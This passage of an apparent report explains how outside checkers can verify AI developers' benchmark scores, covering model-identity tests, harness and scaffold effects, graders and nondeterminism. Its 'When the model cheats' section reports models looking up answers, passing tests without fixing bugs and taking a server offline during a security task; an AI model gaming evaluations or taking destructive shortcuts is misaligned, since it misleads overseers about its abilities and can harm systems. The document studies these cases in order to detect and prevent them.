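An auditor can learn more by comparing the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. Answers from each source will vary, so the auditor tests whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source do.

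For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same character. The test statistic is then:

average matches within the reference + average matches within the API − 2 × average matches between the two

Suppose two answers from the reference match at 30 positions on average, as do two answers from the API, but an answer from the reference matches one from the API at only 22. The statistic is 30 + 30 − (2 × 22), or 16. If the same model had produced all the answers, the statistic would be close to zero. To find out how large it could be by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers into two new groups and recalculates it. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the sources differ, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

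In simulations, Gao and colleagues used the test to look for models with a hidden watermark or with less precise weights, which make a model cheaper to run. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one Llama model. The test flagged 11 of them as different from the weights that Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints were further from the genuine model than a different model would have been. Those models and services are now long out of date, so this result is weak evidence about endpoints today.

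A significant difference between two sets of answers does not always mean a different score. On a programming benchmark, Gao and colleagues found that the test statistic explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. A checker who finds a significant difference has reason to doubt the comparison with the published score, but cannot tell from the statistic how much the score should have changed.

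### Log-probability tracking

Before writing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, which contain far more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that they could detect changes with a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and an answer of one token. The log probabilities vary a little even between identical requests, so the test needs several responses from each date:

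1. The auditor sends the prompt ten times on each of two dates and records the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. For each token, the auditor averages the log probability on each date and takes the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. The average of these differences over all the tokens is the test statistic, S.
4. The auditor pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S, repeating this many times.
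5. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the real value.

If only 8 of 1,000 random splits gave an S that large, the p-value would be 0.8%, and the auditor would conclude that something had changed.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them a little more, adding noise to the weights or deleting some of them. They scored each method by how often it found a larger difference between the original and an altered version than between the original and itself, so guessing would score 50%. Log-probability tracking scored 91.5%, a short algebra test scored 87.8%, and Gao and colleagues' model equality testing scored 67.0%. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary extra training, but it had trouble with a lighter form of retraining that changes the weights much less. At GPT-4.1's prices,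 checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents with log-probability tracking, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra test.

They also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them affecting models with public weights. They compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it, and flagged a change only if S exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They did not use the p-value for this part because, with 189 endpoints tested every hour, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean more than 200 false alarms a day. A rule this strict will miss small changes. They also could not confirm the changes they flagged. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to share details, although Nebius said that it changes its systems regularly.

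None of the 37 alerts concerned OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of those endpoints was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which Chauvin and colleagues tracked from June to December 2025. A few months later, Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprints for the same snapshot. The periods don't overlap, but together the results suggest that most fingerprint changes leave the model's output roughly the same.

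The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, returned log probabilities. An unwilling developer can also switch them off.

### Allowing for harmless differences

Text comparisons can react strongly to small changes in the serving configuration. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each of five open models three different system prompts, the shortest of which was a single space. The weights stayed the same, so any report of a different model was a false alarm. Model equality testing gave 10 false alarms in 15 comparisons (67%), and another text-based test gave 8 (53%).

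The AgentProv test gave one (7%). It records which tool a model picks when several would do equally well, such as three calendar programs with different names, and ignores the wording of answers. Each model's choices are stable, and a new system prompt rarely changes them. The test still told apart all 630 pairs of 36 models.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for catching companies that secretly answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. The test uses only the text of the API's answers and allows for a range of honest settings. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if the genuine model had written it. A different temperature or a default system prompt tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, whereas a second model adds a few very surprising ones. The auditor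 therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers whose surprise still exceeds the expected level by more than three standard deviations.

The auditor sets a limit on odd answers by repeating the procedure on the genuine copy under 16 to 19 plausible settings. For each setting, the auditor finds the count that batches from the genuine copy exceed 5% of the time, then takes the highest of these counts as the limit. In one series of tests, the limit was 7 odd answers out of 200.

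The test's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the correct model. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 conditions. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. It detected that release only 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the longer answers came from it. This matters because a developer's unannounced update would usually produce a model closely related to the original.

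A customer may only want to know whether a reseller is cheating, but a checker wants to know about any change that could affect the score, including a hidden system prompt. An alarm caused by such a prompt is therefore useful, provided the checker does not report it as a swapped model. Testing both the model's text and its choice of tools would help to tell the two apart. If the text has changed but the choice of tools has not, a new prompt or setting is more likely than new weights.

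Evaluators can also look for hidden prompts by comparing token counts. APIs usually report how many tokens a request contained, and Wang and colleagues compared this figure with their own count. A higher reported count suggests that the provider added text. Of 75 endpoints they scanned on OpenRouter, 44% departed from the model's official format in some way.

### Why closed models need a baseline

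All of these tests need a trusted reference to compare the model with. When the model is open, the auditor can download the weights. When a company resells a closed model, the auditor can use the original developer's API. But when the auditor is checking the developer itself, the developer's API cannot be assumed trustworthy. Mei and colleagues' method needs the weights, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot work on a closed model without a trusted reference.

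The checker can avoid this problem by collecting a baseline when the developer runs its evaluation, then comparing the model with it at the time of the re-run. A second method from October 2026, described in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), would suit this well. The auditor asks a model five simple questions, for example to choose a number, a letter or a colour from a list. Models tend to choose some answers more often than others, so the auditor collects 1,000 answers to each question as a baseline and compares them with 50 answers to each at every later check.

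Suppose a model chose the number 7 in 600 of its 1,000 baseline answers. In a later batch of 50, about 30 sevens would be normal, while 15 would be strong evidence of a change. For each question, a chi-squared test turns the difference between the two sets of answers into a p-value. The auditor then combines the five p-values:

T = average of tan(π(½ − p))

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T) / π

The formula gives the most weight to the smallest p-values, which helps when only one question reveals the change. If one question gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. A simple average would be 0.4, and the change would be missed.

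Miao and colleagues tried the method on 16 models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of the verdicts were correct. A baseline for one of these models cost between 6 and 96 cents, and each later check cost less than 5 cents.

However, the method is unreliable when settings change. When Miao and colleagues changed only the system prompt, answer format or sampling settings, the test often flagged a model that had not changed, and with their larger changes it flagged GPT-6 Sol every time. The checker therefore has to record the baseline's exact settings and reuse them. A positive result then means that some part of the serving configuration has changed, but does not show which part.

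The baseline should come from the same endpoint as the developer's evaluation, and from about the same time. If the checker waits until the public release, the baseline can show only whether the model has changed since that release, and the developer may have tested an earlier version. Before release, the checker depends on the developer for access, and a dishonest developer could connect the checker to a different model. An inspector who watches the official test could reduce this risk by adding the baseline questions to the same session. Spreading the questions over the whole testing period would also help, so that the baseline includes the normal rotation of software and hardware.

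Suppose the checker in the invented case asks the 250 questions on the day of the re-run. If the answers match the baseline, a change of model becomes a less likely explanation for the 6-point gap, though a subtle update could have gone undetected. If they don't match, the checker should ask for the original version before concluding anything about the 38%.

### Developers that recognise the test

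A developer that can recognise the test queries can defeat any test based on outputs by treating them differently from other queries. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that such tests are good at detecting unintended changes but cannot prove a model's identity if the provider has prepared for them. They suggest using some public queries, which anyone can repeat, and some private ones that change over time. A provider that had prepared only for the public queries would then show a change on the private ones.

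Private queries are harder to arrange for a closed model because the checker needs a baseline for each query, and collecting it shows the query to the developer. The checker can send many more queries at the start than any single check needs and keep secret which ones it will reuse. Cheating then takes more work but is still possible.

### Archives, hashes and signed records

Stronger evidence has to come from the model's files or the machines that run it. The developer could archive a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) together with the system prompt, filters, settings and software used in the test. It could also hash those files on the day of the test and place the hash in escrow with an outsider. Or it could sign each answer in a way that ties the answer to a particular configuration.

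| Remedy | What it offers the checker | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Archived checkpoint | The original version, even after the developer has updated or withdrawn it | Whether the archive is really the version that produced the published score |
| Hash held in escrow | Proof that the archived files have not changed since the deposit | Whether the developer deposited the hash of the model it tested, and whether its API uses those files |
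| Signed serving records | Evidence that a particular configuration produced a particular answer | Whether the developer set up the signing system honestly |

After a model is updated, a checker can repeat the original test only with an archived copy of the old version. A hash or signature can reveal that the model has changed, but can't restore that version.

Signed records come closest to proving whether two tests used the same model. If the developer kept the signed answers from its own evaluation, the checker could confirm that the same configuration produced those answers and the new ones. Ristea and Mavroudis favour this approach, using secure enclaves, for decisions by regulators. It would reveal routine updates, different versions for different users, and changes that the developer had tried to conceal. But running it for a commercial service would require special hardware and key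 management that AI companies do not yet have. For research, where concealment is less of a worry, Ristea and Mavroudis consider output-based tests good enough to warn that a model has probably changed.

Until signing becomes practical, a checker could combine the other methods. The developer would archive the model and deposit its hash on the day of the test, and the checker would collect a baseline of the model's answers during the test. At the re-run, a matching hash would show that the archive had not changed, and matching answers would be good evidence that it held the model the developer had tested.

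## Rebuilding the test setup

Even if the checker has good evidence that the model is the one the developer tested, the gap between 38% and 44% in the hypothetical case could come from differences in the test setup. Before blaming the developer, the checker needs to know how much the wording of the instructions, the time allowed and the strictness of the marking can change a score.

### One question under two harnesses

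Even a multiple-choice question can be scored in several ways. An invented example is "Why does ice float on water?", with the options (A) "It is colder", (B) "It is less dense than liquid water", (C) "It contains salt" and (D) "It is heavier".

One harness shows the model the question and the options, then compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. If B gets 45% and A gets 30%, the harness records B, the correct answer.

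Another harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, multiplying together the probabilities of their words. Option A has three words. If the model gives each a probability of 0.4, the whole answer gets 0.4³, or 6.4%. Option B has seven words, and even at 0.5 each the answer gets only 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. If C and D get less than A, the harness records A and marks the model wrong. (Some harnesses correct for length.)

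A harness can also let the model write freely and then search the text for a letter. If the model writes "As ice is less dense, the answer is B", a harness that takes the first capital A, B, C or D will record the "A" in "As" as the answer.

Differences like these caused a public dispute in 2023 over MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face found that the model LLaMA 65B scored about 64% with the benchmark's original code, which compares answer letters, and 49% with a popular harness that compared full answers. Falcon 40B scored about 56% and 53% respectively, so which model ranked higher depended on the code used.

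In 2024, Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of prompts, such as the spacing, the capitalization and the separators between a label and its text. LLaMA-2-13B's scores differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats, though this was an extreme case with a model that is now old and weak. The prompts also contained a few worked examples, which show a model what form its answer should take, so a checker should reuse the developer's examples in the same order.

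### Hidden dates

Newer models are still sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Many systems insert the current date into the system prompt, where users can't see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the same questions with every date in 2024 and changed nothing else. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on programming and 14 on school mathematics. The effect was larger when the model wrote out its reasoning, probably because one changed word early on can lead to a different argument. Adding five worked examples to the prompt barely reduced the effect.

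These figures compare the two most extreme dates in a year, so scores from two ordinary dates would usually be much closer. But a checker almost always runs the test on a different day from the developer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, with its reasoning switched off, over one week in December 2025. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, varied by up to 4 points during the week. Repeating the test on the same day gave the same score every time.

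No date was reliably better than the others, so a developer can't gain much by choosing one in advance, but it could still test on many days and publish the best result. The remedy is to remove the date from the prompt, or to use a fixed date and report it. With a closed model, the checker may need the developer's help to do either.

### Token limits and reasoning effort

Many models can reason at length before they answer, and the harness sets their reasoning effort and when to cut them off. These settings can greatly lower a score. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, scored 7.9% on a 500-question mathematics test because it repeated itself until it reached the 32,768-token limit on 93% of the problems. After GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of Qwen's weights, the model scored 48.1%.

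That looked like a sixfold improvement in mathematics, but the edit had mostly stopped the model from getting stuck in loops. When someone re-ran the original model with its "thinking" mode off, which is the default, it scored between 44% and 52% with the same token limit. A checker who copied the original setup would have reproduced the 7.9% and missed this.

### The scaffold and ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolds can matter even more when the model has to act over many steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

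The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in the official harness of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its hidden reasoning after every move, and also lost its oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

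ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the benchmark, gives the older GPT-6 Astra's scores at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points with the standard setup and by about 3 with the adapted one. Because the effect depends on the rest of the setup, a checker can't apply a fixed correction for a difference in reasoning effort. Trying every combination isn't feasible either, since these twelve runs cost about $359,000.

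The right score depends on the claim being checked. ARC Prize defended its standard setup by saying that avoiding provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. OpenAI replied that customers use its models with those settings on. Both points seem correct, and ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

Comparing scores from different setups can mislead. On the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one column for the benchmark, puts GPT-6.2 ahead by 100% to 97.7%. The same column lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8%, from the official harness, and GPT-6 at almost 100%, from a different setup. A reader who assumed both scores came from the same setup would greatly overestimate how much the model itself had improved.

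ARC-AGI-3 is probably unusually sensitive to the choice of scaffold, because success depends heavily on remembering earlier moves. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model with a common scaffold and with one made by its developer. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the models' average effects on the score spanned 45 points, compared with only 9 for the scaffolds.

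So the model usually matters far more. But the eight models ranged from very small ones to the best available at the time, and a developer's nearest rival will be much closer in capability than that. A 9-point difference is also more than enough to move the invented model from 38% past its 40% threshold.

### Memory and time limits

An agent's test result also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic measured this by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line terminal, with six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure problems, such as the system shutting down a task that briefly used too much memory, compared with 0.5% without limits.

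Small amounts of extra memory mainly prevented crashes. Larger amounts let the model solve tasks in ways that were otherwise impossible, such as installing big software packages. On SWE-bench, which is less demanding, five times the memory raised the score by only about 1.5 points. Time limits can also affect scores, because a model that responds slowly on a busy day gets fewer steps before time runs out.

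### Tasks and attempts on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs that a model has to fix in open-source software. Developers reported it in release after release, so readers naturally compared the scores. The methods behind them kept changing:

| Release | Tasks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Shell, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off |
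| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4; average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 trials |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini | 477 | Average of 4 trials |
| Gemini 3 | 500, apparently | Shell, file and submit tools; average of 10 trials |

Leaving out 23 tasks can change a model's score. Suppose a model would solve 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. If it would have failed all 23 omitted tasks, its score on the other 477 is 400/477, or 83.9%. If it would have solved them all, its score is 377/477, or 79.0%. A developer may have an innocent reason for leaving tasks out, such as being unable to run them on its computers, but the checker still needs a list of the omitted tasks.

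The number of trials matters less than how the developer combines them. An average of 25 trials has the same expected value as a single trial but varies less. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds can raise the expected score a lot. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Majority voting, in which the harness submits the model's most common answer, also changes the expected score. OpenAI used votes of 64 answers for its o1 model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and votes of 8 for o3.

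### Graders and faulty rebuilds

Changing the grader can change the result even when the model's answers stay the same. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) regraded two systems' saved answers, changing only the answer key, which they replaced with a corrected version. The ranking reversed, but the gap under the new key was small enough to be due to chance.

Some graders reject correct work. Shi and colleagues had experts review the hardest tasks in their collection, and the experts rejected about a third as broken. In one programming task, the grader checked for exact labels and log messages that were not in the instructions. In another, it rejected correct and safe code whose structure differed from a hand-written solution.

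The collection also shows how a rebuilt test can go wrong. Shi and colleagues converted the benchmarks to a common format, but the converted versions of four GAIA2 tasks never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt ran out of time whatever the model did. A checker whose rebuilt test had the same bug would report a score that was far too low and might accuse the developer of inflating its own.

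Shi and colleagues look for such faults with parity experiments. They run the same model and agent several times on the original benchmark and on the converted one, then compare the average scores. A checker can do this with a cheap open model before spending money on the developer's model. If the open model gets clearly different scores in the two setups, the rebuild needs fixing. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the rebuild is correct, because a cheap model may never get far enough into a task to reach the bug.

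### When the model cheats

Models sometimes get credit without doing the task, and the developer and the checker may treat those successes differently. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, searched its own records for such cases in 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, it found three successes where GPT-5 had looked up the answer online and one where o3 had. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 twice copied from a later version of the software, and o4-mini passed five by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the bug. In CVE-Bench, where models have to exploit a particular security flaw, GPT-4o instead took a server offline by flooding it with random data.

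Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of these benchmarks, and failed attempts were much more common. For example, models often tried to guess the Cybench answers and never succeeded. The search may have missed some cases, so the counts could be too low, and the models are now more than a year old.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI models to read the transcripts, because there are too many for people to read and spot checks will miss rare behaviour. CAISI gave its AI reviewers the intended solution to each task and examples of what to flag, combined several reviewers' verdicts, and had people confirm the successful cases. Evaluators can discard the affected attempts if cheating is rare, but if it is common, CAISI suggests adding a check to the grader that marks them as failures.

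The choice can decide the result. Suppose the checker in the invented case finds that the model cheated on 12 of its 88 successes:

| Treatment of the 12 cheating runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 88 / 200 | 44.0% |
| Discard them | 76 / 188 | 40.4% |
| Count them as failures | 76 / 200 | 38.0% |

The developer's 38% might therefore be accurate for a test with a stricter rule on cheating. The checker should first apply the developer's rule to see whether they can reproduce the reported score.

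But discarding a run or counting it as a failure doesn't show whether the model could have done the task without the loophole. For a dangerous ability, it is better to close the loophole and rerun those 12 tasks. The model would need to succeed on only four of them to reach the 40% threshold.

Closing a loophole or rewording the rules changes the test. CAISI once told models not to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw, although it considered downloading the source code reasonable. A model that strictly followed the instruction would have been at a disadvantage. CAISI has since rewritten that rule, and now runs coding tests without internet access. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading other evaluators' transcripts.

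### Two runs instead of one

A checker who has the resources for two runs can use both the developer's harness and a new one. The first run uses the developer's exact setup and tests whether the developer reported its result honestly and accurately. The second uses the checker's own setup and tests whether the result depends on favourable or weak choices in the developer's setup.

Before the first run, the checker should compare the setup with the system card. An undisclosed advantage, such as extra attempts, is misreporting even if the re-run produces the same score.

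The second run matters most for dangerous abilities. If the developer did a poor job of elicitation (drawing out the model's best performance), anyone who copies its setup will get the same low score and will seem to confirm a result that understates what the model can do.

Suppose the first run in the invented case gives 77 of 200, or 38.5%. The checker then switches to a scaffold that condenses long histories and allows ten times as many tokens. The score rises to 104 of 200, or 52%. The developer reported its test accurately, but the model is well above the 40% threshold and the company should apply the stricter security. Whether the company also broke a promise depends on what it had said about elicitation. OpenAI calls avoidable weak elicitation a "measurement failure", and wants evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if performance is still improving at the largest budget they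 tried.

| First run: developer's setup | Second run: checker's setup | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | The report is accurate, and the result doesn't depend much on the setup |
| Agrees | Higher | The report is accurate, but the developer's setup was weak |
| Agrees | Lower | The developer's setup was favourable, or the checker's is poor |
| Disagrees | Not yet useful | The model, the setup or the score may differ from the description |

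A higher score in the second run is much stronger evidence about the model's ability than a lower one. If the model solves 104 tasks without cheating, it has the ability to solve them, whereas a score of 50 may only mean that the checker built a poor scaffold. Someone who checked GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup would have got about 70%, and would have been wrong to accuse OpenAI of fabricating the difference.

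The strength of the checker's setup should depend on the claim. For claims about a dangerous ability, OpenAI recommends the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably be expected to have. For a claim that one model beats another, it recommends the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with either a shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds chosen in advance. It also asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent. That is a sensible minimum, but if a checker used only Codex, the developer would have chosen the setup for both the original test and the re-run.

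The checker should develop its setup on separate practice tasks and finalize it before the second run. Otherwise it could try twenty scaffolds on the real test and publish whichever result looked worst for the developer. If the two runs differ, changing one part of the setup at a time on a few dozen tasks can help locate the cause. Re-scoring the saved answers with the other grader is an easy first step.

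Two runs cost at least twice as much as one. A checker with a small budget could do the first run for every selected result and the second only for dangerous-capability scores, especially those a developer uses to justify weaker safeguards.

### What the developer has to hand over

To repeat a test exactly, the checker needs at least the following from the developer, in confidence where publication would be dangerous:

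- the exact version of the task set, with a list of any tasks left out and the reasons
- the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt, the worked examples and any inserted date
- the temperature, reasoning effort and maximum output length
- the code for the harness and scaffold, including the tools, the internet access and the way it stores or shortens the history
- the limits on tokens, steps and time for each task, and the memory and processors available
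- the number of attempts, the method of combining them and the treatment of crashed runs
- the grader and answer key, with the rule for extracting answers and, if an AI model does the grading, its snapshot and prompt
- the safeguards that were active, and how the grader counted refusals
- the rules on cheating, the method of looking for it and the treatment of the runs affected
- the transcript and score of every attempt, including those that the developer left out of the published result

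## Why identical runs give different scores

Even if the checker in the invented case has the right model and has rebuilt the setup exactly, the new score will probably differ from 38%, because a language model rarely produces the same long answer twice. Developers build in some of this variation on purpose, but much of it is an unintended effect of how computers add numbers.

### Randomness by design

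The software picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model calculated. The temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no". At a temperature of 1, the software picks a token at random using those probabilities. At 0.5, it first squares them to get 0.36 and 0.16, then rescales them to add up to 1, which raises the probability of "yes" to about 69%. At 0, it always picks the most likely token.

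A formula turns a starting number, called the seed, into a random-looking sequence of draws, so the same seed always gives the same draws. Fixing the seed should therefore produce identical text, as should setting the temperature to zero. In practice, neither does so reliably, and Anthropic warns in its software documentation that results vary somewhat even at a temperature of zero.

### Sums that depend on their order

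Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Imagine one that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The other two 4s disappear in the same way, and the total is 1,000. If it adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 1,000 and 8. Their sum is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. (The true total is 1,012.)

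*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why a model adds numbers in different orders. The company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got identical results. This is evidence against a common explanation, that the chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable sequence.

The order in which a chip adds numbers depends mainly on how many requests it is handling. Servers process requests from different users in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example with two processors. If only one request has arrived, the software splits its sum between the processors to keep both busy, and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor can take whole sums and add from left to right. With the numbers above, a user would get 1,010 on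 a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

### How one token redirects an answer

These rounding errors are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) describes a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another run of the same question. Even at a temperature of zero, the model chose different words in the two runs, and everything it wrote afterwards built on that choice.

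A fixed seed would not have prevented this. Suppose the seed produces a draw of 0.48, and the software picks "know" whenever the draw is below that word's probability. It would pick "know" in the first run and another word in the second. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the other requests in a batch significantly affected token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but had much less effect on those near 0 or 1. A long answer with many close choices is therefore more likely to diverge than a short one.

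Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so different text doesn't always mean a different score.

### The effect of numerical precision

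Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores changed at a temperature of zero. They ran each of four small open models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, using three number formats. BF16, a common format, keeps between two and three significant digits, FP16 about three and FP32 about seven. The table gives the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points.

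| Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy (programming) | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |

The 9.15-point standard deviation is so large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. Scores varied less for models that don't reason at length, with a standard deviation of 1.92 points for Llama-3.1-8B on the same test. But with BF16, the text of more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers on MATH500 diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% with FP32.

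FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, which makes it impractical for many commercial services. An alternative is to average scores over repeated runs. Yuan and colleagues tested this on AIME'24 at a temperature of 0.7. Across six hardware setups, the model's BF16 scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points when averaged over 16 runs and 0.4 points when averaged over 64.

### Batch-invariant computation

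Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the four-number example, the software would always calculate (a + b) + (c + d), even when splitting the sum is slower. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Using the fixed order slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the fixed order, or 42 after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a version in SGLang, a popular program for running models, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. The slowdown can also affect other users' requests. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed identical output forced a whole batch of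 11 onto the slower method, and the server's output fell by 56%.

Zhao and colleagues found a faster method. They process each prompt separately, then fill the batch with dummy requests while the model generates text. This keeps the batch size constant, so fast software always adds numbers in the same order. In one test, a single generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant software and 32.6 with their method.

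A "deterministic" setting does not always make results identical. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program, by changing the batch, splitting up the prompt and reusing earlier calculations. Three of the four configurations gave identical results with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four showed differences in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. Qin and colleagues compared the raw numbers behind each token down to the last bit, so some of these differences would not have changed the output text. Their own program matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than the normal modes.

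### Agents and their surroundings

Runs of an agent have more opportunities to diverge because the agent acts over many steps, and each result affects its next decision. A tool may time out on one run and not on another, or a website may change between runs.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models with two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

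Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation between runs. One model's ten scores at that setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Another model's average fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero. A checker who lowered the temperature to get a steadier score could therefore get a much lower score, with most of the variation between runs remaining.

Better-designed tests can remove some of the variation. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench recalibrates the time, memory and processing power for each task, following the method in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

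### AI graders

An AI grader is also a language model, so it may mark the same answer differently from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the grader's majority verdict on that question. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so the graders would be more consistent on easier cases.

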